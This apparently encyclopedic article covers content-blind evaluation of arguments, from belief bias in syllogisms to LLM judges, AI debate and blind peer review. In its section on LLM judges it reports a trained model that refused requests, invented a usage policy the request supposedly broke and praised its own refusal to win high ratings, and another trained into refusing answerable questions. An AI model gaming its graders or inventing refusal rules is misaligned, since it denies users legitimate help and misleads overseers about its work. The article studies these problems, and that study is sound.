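# Content-blind evaluation: judging arguments without knowing what they argue

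## What does it mean to judge an argument without knowing what it argues?

Content-blind evaluation means scoring arguments without knowing which conclusion they support or, in its strictest form, what topic they are about. The judge may be a person or a computer program. The aim is to keep the judge's opinion of the conclusion from influencing the assessment of the reasoning. Someone who already thinks a policy works may accept a weak argument for it and find fault with a strong one against it. Scientific journals and laboratories take related precautions, such as reviewing a study before anyone knows its results. The idea has also come up in work on overseeing artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems may produce arguments that their overseers cannot easily check. The obvious drawback is that a judge who does not know what an argument is about can hardly say whether its premises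 are true. Nobody appears to have published a test of the complete procedure, so the case for it rests on tests of its parts and on inference.

### Arguments and their quality

An argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines it, is a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. An invented example about traffic on a bridge:

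- P1: Car counts at the bridge fell 12% in the year after a bus line opened.
- P2: No other likely cause changed that year.
- P3: A fall that follows a change, with no other likely cause, is probably due to that change.
- Conclusion: The bus line cut car traffic.

An argument can go wrong because a premise is false, or because the premises would not support the conclusion even if they were true. Logicians test for these faults separately. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. For example, if all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid, but it is unsound because its premises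 are false.

To show an argument's form, a logician replaces the words for things and properties with letters and keeps words such as "all" and "no". The toaster argument becomes "All A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are C." A reader can see that this is valid without knowing what the letters stand for. The dominant view among logicians is that validity depends only on form, while the truth of the premises depends on content. Content-blind evaluation builds on that division, because checking validity seems to require no knowledge of the subject.

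In practice, an argument's form and content are harder to separate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table that is circular and therefore not square. The conclusion seems to follow, but replacing the words with letters gives "x is F; therefore x is not G", which is not a valid form. One remedy is to add the unstated premise that nothing is both circular and square, but someone who understands the words has to do this before they are replaced.

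The bus-line argument is also defeasible, meaning that its premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, and further information can undo it. News that the traffic counter was broken for two months would badly damage the case for the bus line, whereas a valid deductive argument stays valid whatever premise one adds. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) notes that most arguments in ordinary language are defeasible. Soundness is too strict a standard for them, so argumentation theorists ask for cogency instead, which requires premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it.

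Cogency is the logical side of argument quality, and Wachsmuth and colleagues add two others. Rhetorical quality is how well an argument persuades an audience, through clear language, credibility or emotional appeal. Dialectical quality is how much an argument helps settle a disagreement, which includes answering foreseeable objections. The bus-line argument might be cogent but still fail to persuade a town council, and it might not address the obvious objection that drivers had moved to another bridge.

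A judge's opinions can affect a rating even when the judge tries to rate only the logic. The same paper discusses an argument against the death penalty whose first premise is that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life. Some readers will reject that premise, and therefore the argument, however coherent the rest is. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth et al., 2020) distinguishes qualities that linguistic features are likely to reflect, such as an argument's arrangement, from relevance, which depends on context, and acceptability, which depends on knowledge of the topic. Removing the topic therefore removes both a source of bias and the information needed to judge acceptability, which is one part of cogency.

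### When the judge is a language model

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, used to rate or compare texts. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, express this as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes one or more candidate texts C and returns a result R, which may be a score for each candidate, a ranking or a selection of the best. Such judges agree only partly with people about argument quality. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had twelve models compare pairs of arguments, and the best reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 with human raters, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

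These ratings matter most when they are used to train other models. In reinforcement learning, the judge's rating of each answer serves as the reward, and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent, so a quirk in the ratings can shape how the model behaves. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 such trainings, in which small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge, set to a strict threshold, rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model it trained then refused 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously been able to answer, though none of these questions had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly. A majority vote of five judges caused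 the same kind of loss, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) similarly cautions that combining judges reduces their individual biases but not the ones they share.

Those results concern short factual answers, so extending them to arguments is an inference. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, come closer to testing arguments. They trained a model on moral dilemmas drawn from novels, using the model's own comparisons of argument quality as the reward. The model became more consistent. On ambiguous scenarios, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of pairs, down from 14.3%. Its moral judgement did not improve. It sided with the narrator of a dispute about as often as before, and its accuracy in matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

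Blinding would address only some of this. A judge that cannot tell a former state from a present one cannot be especially doubtful about former states, but it could still reward the wrong form. Yue and Vance found that a grader that favoured long answers led to long answers on new questions in all eight runs. Models also find tricks that work on almost any question. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising the refusal. Other LLM judges gave these outputs high marks.

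### What a judge may be kept from knowing

Different kinds of blinding hide different things. The most familiar kind hides the author, so a reviewer of the bus-line argument would not learn that the bus company had paid for it. It is uncertain whether this improves human reviewing. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled randomised trials of blinded review and found no clear effect on review quality or rejection rates, with wide margins of error. LLM judges, however, respond to labels of origin. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), they favoured responses labelled as an expert's over those labelled as a human's, and ranked responses labelled as a language model's or as of unknown origin below both.

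When the side is hidden, evaluators know the question but not which answer the argument supports. Scientists who use blind analysis likewise know what they are measuring but not what result they are getting. Stanford News (2015) reports that the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter have called for wider use of this method, in which a computer alters the data to hide the result until the analysis is mostly complete.

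A judge may also know an argument's subject but not its conclusion. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a trial at the journal *BMC Psychology* in which editors and reviewers first assessed a study's rationale and methods without its results. Registered reports, which *Decisions, decisions* describes, go further by having referees approve the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect any data. Withholding results suits experiments because the same method could produce either result. But an author usually chooses an argument's premises because they lead to its conclusion, so removing the conclusion may not hide it, as with the bus-line argument, whose last line any reader could supply.

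The most drastic step is to hide the whole topic, so that the judge would not know the argument concerned buses, bridges or transport at all. In one proposal for overseeing advanced AI systems, the routine that scores an argument as a whole does not need to be given its topic.

An easier but weaker safeguard is to show the judge everything and tell it what to ignore. It is weaker partly because a judge's account of its own reasons is a poor guide to what influenced it. The judges in *The Silent Judge* attributed their verdicts to clarity, fluency or completeness and did not mention the labels that had shifted them. Warnings also have mixed effects. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify* (2026), LLM judges used an incomplete record to check whether documents were up to date, and missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. When two of them were warned that the record was incomplete,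 or it was presented as less authoritative, they again caught most or all of those faults. Their earlier false alarms also returned, which suggests that they ignored the whole record instead of weighing each item. Another judge hardly changed. The same paper cites an experiment in which a warning did not reduce the total influence of earlier scores on LLM judges. Hiding the information well removes the need for the judge to disregard it.

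### A working definition

Let x be an argument. An abstraction function T turns x into T(x), a version with less information, and the judge sees only T(x). The judge is content-blind to the degree that nobody can guess the conclusion of x from T(x) better than chance.

"Chance" here means the success rate, p, of a guesser who has not seen T(x). The leakage is q − p, where q is the success rate of the best guesser who has seen it. If 60% of the arguments in a collection favour "yes", a guesser who always says "yes" is right 60% of the time. If the best guesser who has seen T(x) is right 75% of the time, the leakage is 15 percentage points. Leakage is hard to measure because a weak guesser's failure is little evidence that a better one would fail.

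Zero leakage is easy to achieve but useless by itself. If a function turned every argument into a blank page, every argument would get the same score. If T gives the same output for a good argument and a bad one, no judge can tell them apart. T has to remove information that points to the conclusion and keep information that bears on quality, but some information does both.

The definition also splits the work between two parties. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that when data are blinded, one person conceals the outcome and another designs the analysis. With arguments, whoever or whatever applies T reads the full text. A biased translator could tidy up the arguments it likes before the judge sees them, so blinding the judge moves part of the risk of bias to the translation.

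### The bus-line argument in three versions

The text above is the first version. The second is an argument network, with one node for each premise and one for the conclusion. The arrows from P1, P2 and P3 join before they reach the conclusion, because each premise gives it little support alone. Logic textbooks call such premises linked, and call reasons that support a conclusion separately convergent. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) traces the distinction to Stephen Thomas in 1977. A survey in which bus passengers reported that they used to drive would be a convergent reason and would have its own arrow.

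The third version puts letters for content, with E for the opening of the bus line and M for car traffic at the bridge:

- P1: M fell 12% in the year after E.
- P2: No other likely cause changed that year.
- P3: A fall that follows a change, with no other likely cause, is probably due to that change.
- Conclusion: E reduced M.

| Version | What a judge can check | What the judge does not see |
|---|---|---|
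| Text | Truth of the premises, strength of the step, style, missing objections | Nothing |
| Network with the text in its nodes | The same, one node at a time, and which premises depend on each other | Nothing |
| Network with empty nodes | Number of premises and how they connect | All content, including whether the step makes sense |
| Letters | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises as stated | What E and M are, and so whether P1 and P2 are true |

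A judge who sees only the letters and knows nothing about buses can still find one flaw. P3 supports only the claim that E *probably* reduced M, but the conclusion omits "probably".

Whether a second flaw is visible depends on the translator. P1 is about car counts at the bridge, while the original conclusion is about car traffic. Using M for both hides the difference. If the translator gives car traffic its own letter, a gap appears between the premises and the conclusion. This gap matters because drivers might have gone to another bridge, which would change the counts at this one without changing car traffic as a whole.

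P3 looks like a general rule that a judge could assess in any subject, but the philosopher John Norton would disagree. On his theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, facts about the particular domain justify inductive inferences, and universal formal rules do not. For example, if traffic on this bridge often swings by 15% from one year to the next for no visible reason, a 12% fall is weak evidence of anything, and a judge who sees only the letters can't know that.

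The letters hide less than they seem to. A judge who has heard that the council is debating whether the bus line cut traffic can tell from "E reduced M" which side the argument takes. A judge who has heard nothing will find the topic much harder to guess, and must either take P1 and P2 on trust or rely on someone who has read the text to judge them.

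## How far does knowing the conclusion distort a judge's rating?

The clearest evidence that a conclusion can distort a verdict comes from deductive logic. Validity depends only on form, so people who judge two arguments of the same form differently must be responding to the content. Psychologists call the tendency to accept an argument more readily because one believes its conclusion belief bias.

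### Belief bias in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested students on syllogisms, arguments in which two premises link three categories. One had the premises that no cigarettes are cheap and that some addictive things are cheap, and the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. It was valid, and its conclusion is easy to believe. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" keeps the argument valid but changes the conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive", which is hard to believe. The researchers also wrote invalid arguments for each conclusion, which made four conditions. They put most of the syllogisms in short passages resembling news articles and told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true. The students then said whether the conclusion necessarily followed.

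| Share who said the conclusion followed | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when they conflicted. In the later experiments, they got 48% and 43% of the conflicting cases right, but the bias remained large.

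One group in the second experiment saw only the premises and showed the same pattern, so the news-style passages did not cause it. Nor had the students misunderstood the task. In the third experiment, the instructions told them to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically from the passage, and repeated this at the end. They still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. *When fast logic meets slow belief* suggests that such averages may mix two strategies, answering by logic and answering by belief. If so, individual students seem to have switched between them, because whether a student accepted one valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion hardly predicted whether the same student accepted another.

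Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a conclusion they agree with uncritically and check the logic only when they disagree. They compared this with a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people accepted research at face value when its results matched their beliefs but criticised its design and methods when the results did not. Journal referees who know a study's results may do the same. A belief can also bias people who have no stake in it. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the example that all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers. Many people call this argument valid, although the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

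### Worse reasoning or a lower threshold?

The table seems to show that people reason worse about conclusions they believe. In the first experiment, people accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but accepted both equally often when it was believable. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that comparing percentages this way is misleading, and that belief changes only how readily people say "valid".

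Their argument uses signal detection theory, a model of decisions under uncertainty. In this model, each argument gives the reader an impression of strength, and the reader says "valid" whenever this impression exceeds a threshold t. The distance d between the average impressions of valid and invalid arguments measures how well the reader can tell the two apart. Both d and t are in standard deviations, and t is measured from the average for invalid arguments. The reader then accepts a share Φ(d − t) of valid arguments and Φ(−t) of invalid ones, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

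A reader with d = 1 and a threshold of 1.5 accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones. With a threshold of 0, the same reader accepts 84% and 50%, and with a threshold of −1, 98% and 84%. The gap between the two rates goes from 24 points to 34 and then to 14, although the reader's ability has not changed. Belief could therefore alter the gap just by moving the threshold.

Trippas and colleagues applied this model to 22 studies in which 993 people had rated their confidence in each verdict. The distance between valid and invalid arguments was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the two estimates overlapped widely. The analysis made it about seven times as probable as before that there was practically no difference. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, reached the same conclusion using a different version of the model.

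The dispute is not quite over. Klauer and Kellen contested the 2010 analysis, and Trippas and colleagues found signs that the effect depends on a person's reasoning ability. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, an earlier study found that belief also affected accuracy when people of higher ability judged complex syllogisms without a time limit. Someone appointing a judge would normally choose those conditions.

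A judge who sets a lower threshold for conclusions they believe can still correctly rank two arguments for the same conclusion. But the judge can misrank arguments for opposite conclusions, because they accept weaker arguments for the side they believe. One could correct for this by having the judge rate many arguments on each side and subtracting each side's average from its ratings, but that would also erase any real difference in average quality between the sides.

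### Language models as judges

Language models also show belief bias on syllogisms (*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*). Rating an ordinary argument is a looser task because it has no agreed right answer. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7, using 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims. Some of the claims were matters of opinion, some were misinformation and some were harmful.

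Their simplest comparison is between a claim and its negation, with no argument for either. The sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1, but it scored 6 with "cannot" in place of "can". Human raters gave both versions a 1. All 15 models showed the bias. The average gaps they report for harmful claims range from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. For misinformation, the gap reached 3.4 points in versions of Tulu-3, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 6.

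When models rated a bare assertion 5 or higher, they acknowledged in 88% of their explanations that the sentence offered no evidence. They gave it the high score anyway, usually because the claim was true or widely accepted. In most of the other explanations, they cited a scientific consensus that the sentence had not mentioned.

Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompt templates, including one that told the model to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation, and instructions to judge independently widened it in 35–43% of conditions.

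The tests with longer texts matter more, because a one-sentence claim is an odd thing to rate for persuasiveness. Seven models graded well-written essays that shared a structure but reached different conclusions. Gemma-2-9B scored essays with harmful conclusions 3.40 points lower, GPT-4o-mini 2.76 lower and Llama-3.1-8B only 0.24 lower. In simulated debates with identically structured speeches, Gemma-2-9B scored the side defending the true claim 2.22 points higher, and OLMo-3-7B scored it 0.36 higher. When the researchers asked OLMo to explain its reasoning, its gap grew to 2.86. The effect therefore extends to whole arguments, but its size depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

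These gaps may not come entirely from belief. The judge that gave the bleach claim a 1 called it dangerous as well as unfounded, so some of the gap on harmful claims may come from training not to praise harmful text. Training does seem to play a part, since Tulu-3's gap on misinformation rose from 2.44 to 3.29 points after a stage in which the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers attribute the rise to the training data and not the training method, but comparing successive stages cannot separate the two.

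To test whether belief alone could shift ratings, one experiment trained OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising a fictional man, Dr Soriel Anvik. After training, the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, while the score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. The average changes were much smaller, between about 1 and 1.7 points.

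Anvik does not exist, so the trained model's new ratings could not reflect better knowledge of him. The experiment shows that a planted belief is enough to change how a model rates arguments. However, the training was unusually intense, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and 500 through the critical ones, so the experiment gives little idea of how strongly a belief picked up in ordinary training would affect a judge.

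Bare assertions seem to get lower scores when the judge has no firm belief about the question. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to score one-word answers to questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. GPT-4o gave these answers very low scores. The two studies used different prompts, so the contrast is only suggestive.

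### Do stronger models do better?

Most of the models that Zahraei and colleagues list are small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The strongest, DeepSeek v3.2, had the second-largest gap on harmful claims, at 2.51 points, which suggests that greater ability does not reduce the gap.

A January 2026 study, *Judging Against the Reference*, gives more reason for optimism. Lee, Hwang and colleagues gave 13 LLM judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. Each judge only had to say whether the candidate was correct according to the reference, much as an exam marker uses an answer key. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, such as swapping Gianluigi Buffon for someone who was not a footballer in a question about the best goalkeeper. A judge that follows the reference should then accept the wrong answer and reject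 Buffon.

The results below are for science questions, where the researchers took each replacement at random from the same general category.

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

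A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% on the swapped questions, and one that relied entirely on its own knowledge would score close to zero. The main failure was rejecting candidates that matched the swapped reference. The judge's own belief appears to be the cause, because the drop almost disappeared when the researchers swapped in an answer that the judge had given to the question. The drop was also larger for facts that never change, which a model is likely to know well.

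GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four question sets. Lee and colleagues stress that the problem persists in larger models, and within some model families the larger version did worse. But the results for GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen suggest that newer models, trained to reason before they answer, can largely follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. Prompting an older model to reason did not reliably help. With GPT-4o, stronger instructions to follow the reference cut the loss on these science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2, although the same request helped when the wrong answers were plausible.

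Checking an answer against a key is much easier than rating an argument, so GPT-5 might still fail tests like those of Zahraei and colleagues. Judges that gather their own evidence can also go wrong. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives the example of an LLM judge checking whether a program had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. When it first received a false expert assessment, it confirmed the same 200 rows but gave only 0.70 and failed the program. The bias in this example came from someone else's verdict, not the judge's own beliefs. None of these results shows how far the leading models of late 2026 mark down arguments for conclusions they reject.

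### When an implausible conclusion is evidence of a flaw

In these judges' defense, an implausible conclusion is often a good reason to suspect an argument. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so an argument's probability of being sound can't exceed its conclusion's probability of being true. Someone who reads an argument that bleach cures COVID-19, and still gives that conclusion a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, must give the argument at most the same chance of being sound. The same reasoning can show a judge that an argument contains an error even if the judge can't locate it. A mathematician who receives a long proof that 1 equals 2 knows before reading it that it contains a mistake.

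This reply works for soundness but not for validity. The students in the 1983 experiments had to assume that the premises were true, so a conclusion being false was no reason to say that it did not follow. Trippas and colleagues similarly write that relying on prior belief is sensible in many situations but harmful when the task is to assess an argument's form, for instance in court. They add that beliefs are often wrong, and that people need logical reasoning to find out when they are.

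Even when prior belief is relevant, it should count only once. Suppose an overseer gives a conclusion odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, and then receives an argument that is four times as likely to appear if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by four makes them even, so the chance rises to 50%. But if an LLM judge shares the overseer's doubts and therefore rates the argument as worthless, an overseer who takes that rating as a measure of the argument alone stays at 20%, because the same doubt has been counted twice.

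When a judge's beliefs about a conclusion affect its rating of the argument, the harm depends on how reliable those beliefs are. A judge that marks down every argument for drinking bleach will seldom mislead anyone. But when an overseer asks a question because nobody knows the answer, the judge's opinion is poor evidence, and the argument is meant to provide better evidence. In the Anvik experiment, the judge's beliefs were only as reliable as the documents the researchers had chosen for it.

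### Showing the judge both sides

An overseer could show the judge the case for each answer instead of hiding the conclusion. In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried this with 68 people who judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Each participant gave a verdict before and after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

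| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Among mainstream judges, debate was also less likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one, which happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of conversations with a single adviser. Sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single adviser, but the difference was not statistically significant.

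The study is a weak test of whether debate overcomes prior belief. The two groups began with almost the same accuracy, so people's general outlook did little to predict which claims they would get wrong. For example, someone who strongly believes in masks could easily misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. The study also measured whether people reached the right answer, not whether they rated each side's reasoning fairly.

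LLM judges can be unfair even when they see both sides. Zahraei and colleagues staged debates in which the two sides' speeches shared a structure, and the judges still favoured the side they believed. Radharapu and colleagues found that LLM judges of debates on disputed questions tended to keep their initial position, whichever models were debating.

### Bias that comes from presentation

A judge with no opinion about the conclusion can still be biased. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI-written debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. The readers had not seen the story and had no prior reason to favour either side. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device, either anchoring (which exploits people's tendency to stick to what they hear first), logical fallacies,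 technical jargon or extra length. The side using the device sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the device's effect from the strength of the case.

Overall, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept a manipulated version of a debate only if it moved at least one of six LLM judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, so typical jargon or padding may have a smaller effect. The longer speeches also gave an extra supporting reason, so some of the shift towards them may have been justified.

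Only 30% of readers correctly identified the side that was using a device. Those readers chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Readers were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so this difference may be partly because some stories were easier.

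Hiding the conclusion would not have helped these readers, since they had no stake in it. Rewriting the arguments in plain, uniform language might have removed the jargon and some of the padding. Anchoring could survive this if the points stayed in the same order, and so could a fallacy if the translator copied it faithfully. Replacing the content with letters would remove more, but it could also remove useful information. Among the readers who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. That is only a correlation, but a judge who saw letters instead of words could not tell a fingerprint from a grudge, and so could not favour physical evidence.

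## When does a judge who knows less judge better?

An ideal judge never judges better for knowing less. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of evidence is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first, meaning that someone could produce it from the first without looking at the world again. An abstraction function garbles the argument x in this sense, because it produces T(x) from x.

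Half of the theorem is easy to prove. A judge who has x can apply T to it and give whatever verdict T(x) would have led to, so having x can't leave the judge worse off. If u(v) is the value of giving verdict v, then

E[max E(u(v) | x)] ≥ E[max E(u(v) | T(x))],

where "max" means that the judge picks the best verdict given what they have seen, and the outer E averages over all the arguments they might receive.

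The theorem assumes a judge who revises probabilities by Bayes's rule, knows how reliable each piece of evidence is and can ignore whatever is irrelevant. People who show belief bias fail that last condition. Bayes's rule matters because, among a broad class of rules for revising beliefs, it is the only one under which extra information never hurts. The theorem also assumes the arguments are fixed, but people may write better or worse ones depending on what the judge will see. So hiding information can help by stopping a judge from misusing it or by changing what others submit.

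### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how much misuse it takes to make blinding worthwhile. Suppose half of all arguments are sound, and a judge has to say which. A judge who goes by the reasoning is right 75% of the time, and one who goes by the plausibility of the conclusion is right 60% of the time. A judge who goes by plausibility on 40% of arguments and by reasoning on the rest is right 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 60% = 69% of the time.

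Now suppose an abstraction function hides the conclusion, so the judge must rely on the reasoning. The function also removes some useful detail, which lowers the accuracy of reading from 75% to 70%. The blinded judge is still one percentage point more accurate than before.

In general, let a be the accuracy of reading the full argument, b the accuracy of reading the stripped version, c the accuracy of going by plausibility, and s the share of arguments that the sighted judge decides by plausibility. The sighted judge is right a − s(a − c) of the time. Blinding improves accuracy when s is greater than (a − b)/(a − c), which here is 5/15, or one third. With a fixed at 75%, the break-even share varies as follows.

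| Accuracy of reading the stripped version | Break-even share if plausibility is right 50% of the time | Break-even share if plausibility is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 4% | 7% |
| 70% | 20% | 33% |
| 65% | 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 60% | Blinding never pays |

Blinding is most useful on questions where the judge's own opinion is no more accurate than chance. It makes judgments less accurate when that opinion is right more often than a reading of the argument with its content removed.

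The overall figures of 69% and 70% obscure a larger difference. Suppose that 60% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones have plausible conclusions, and that plausibility does not affect how well the judge reads.

| Share the judge accepts | Sighted judge | Blinded judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, plausible conclusion | 85% | 70% |
| Sound, implausible conclusion | 45% | 70% |
| Unsound, plausible conclusion | 55% | 30% |
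| Unsound, implausible conclusion | 15% | 30% |

The sighted judge accepts unsound arguments for plausible conclusions more often than sound arguments for implausible ones. The blinded judge makes almost as many errors, but its errors do not favour either kind of conclusion.

An ideal judge would use both reasoning and plausibility. In this example, that judge would follow the reasoning whenever the two disagreed, and so would still be right 75% of the time. They would use plausibility to decide how confident to be, since their verdict would be right 82% of the time when the two agreed and 67% when they disagreed. Blinding removes this benefit, so teaching a judge to weigh plausibility properly would be better if it worked, but the instructions researchers have tried on LLM judges mostly haven't worked.

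The calculation simplifies real judging in two ways. It assumes that the judge evaluates each argument by either its reasoning or its conclusion, whereas many judges probably blend the two. It also assumes that the abstraction function hides the conclusion completely. A judge who can often guess the conclusion will keep some of the bias and still lose the detail that abstraction removes.

### Changing what people submit

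Hiding information can help even a judge who makes no mistakes. In *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, Taylor and Yildirim (2011) model an evaluator who accepts or rejects projects after seeing an imperfect signal of their quality. She decides in advance whether to also learn each applicant's ability, but she can't commit to a standard for acceptance.

An evaluator who knows that an applicant is able has good reason to be more willing to accept a doubtful project. But the ideal standard has to encourage effort as well as select good projects, and compared with that standard, she is too lenient with able applicants and too strict with less able ones. Applicants who expect to be accepted or rejected regardless of their effort have little reason to work harder. Blind review holds everyone to the same standard, which often gives applicants better incentives, but the evaluator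 loses information that would have helped her choose.

In the model, blind review is better when most applicants are able, when acceptance is worth a lot to them, or when the signal of quality is precise. The last condition is a problem for content-blind evaluation, because removing an argument's content makes the signal of its quality less precise.

Taylor and Yildirim's evaluator is blind to ability, but a similar problem could arise with conclusions. If a judge is known to be lenient toward popular conclusions, people defending those conclusions can succeed with weak arguments, while people on the other side may decide that a careful argument is not worth the effort. Hiding the conclusion would give both sides a reason to improve their reasoning. Taylor and Yildirim did not test this extension of their model.

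The benefit depends on the evaluator being unable to commit to a standard in advance. *Ignorance Is Bliss* (2023) models a firm that decides whether to continue its managers' investments. The firm can do better with a noisier signal of each investment's prospects, because it then scraps more of the middling managers' investments. If it could commit to a policy in advance, it would ignore the signal and back every manager above a certain cut-off. A program's fixed scoring rule is already such a commitment, so the argument from incentives applies mainly to judges whose standards can shift from case to case.

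Blinding also does more harm when the hidden information is more useful. *Blinded versus unblinded review*, a field study of work submitted for presentation, found that reviewers' scores predicted later publication about equally well whether or not the reviewers knew who the authors were, so hiding the names seems to have done little harm. A conclusion is usually more informative than a name, because an argument for a false conclusion can't be sound.

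### Referees who know the results

A referee who rates the same method differently depending on the results is letting the results affect a judgement that should mostly not depend on them.

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a manuscript about an invented experiment to 75 guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a strong advocate of behaviourist psychology. The experiment supposedly tested whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists generally denied that this happens. All the reviewers read the same introduction and method description.

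One group saw results that supported the behaviourist view. A second saw results that contradicted it, because Mahoney had swapped the labels and data of two curves. A third saw no results. The last two groups saw ambiguous results with a discussion that interpreted them as supporting the view for one group and contradicting it for the other. The 67 referees who replied gave these average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6.

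| What the referees saw | Method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Share who noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results supporting their view | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results against their view | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

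Referees rated the same method 1.8 points higher when they presumably liked the results. The groups had only 12 to 14 members each, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. Mahoney also inferred the referees' views from their link with the journal instead of asking them.

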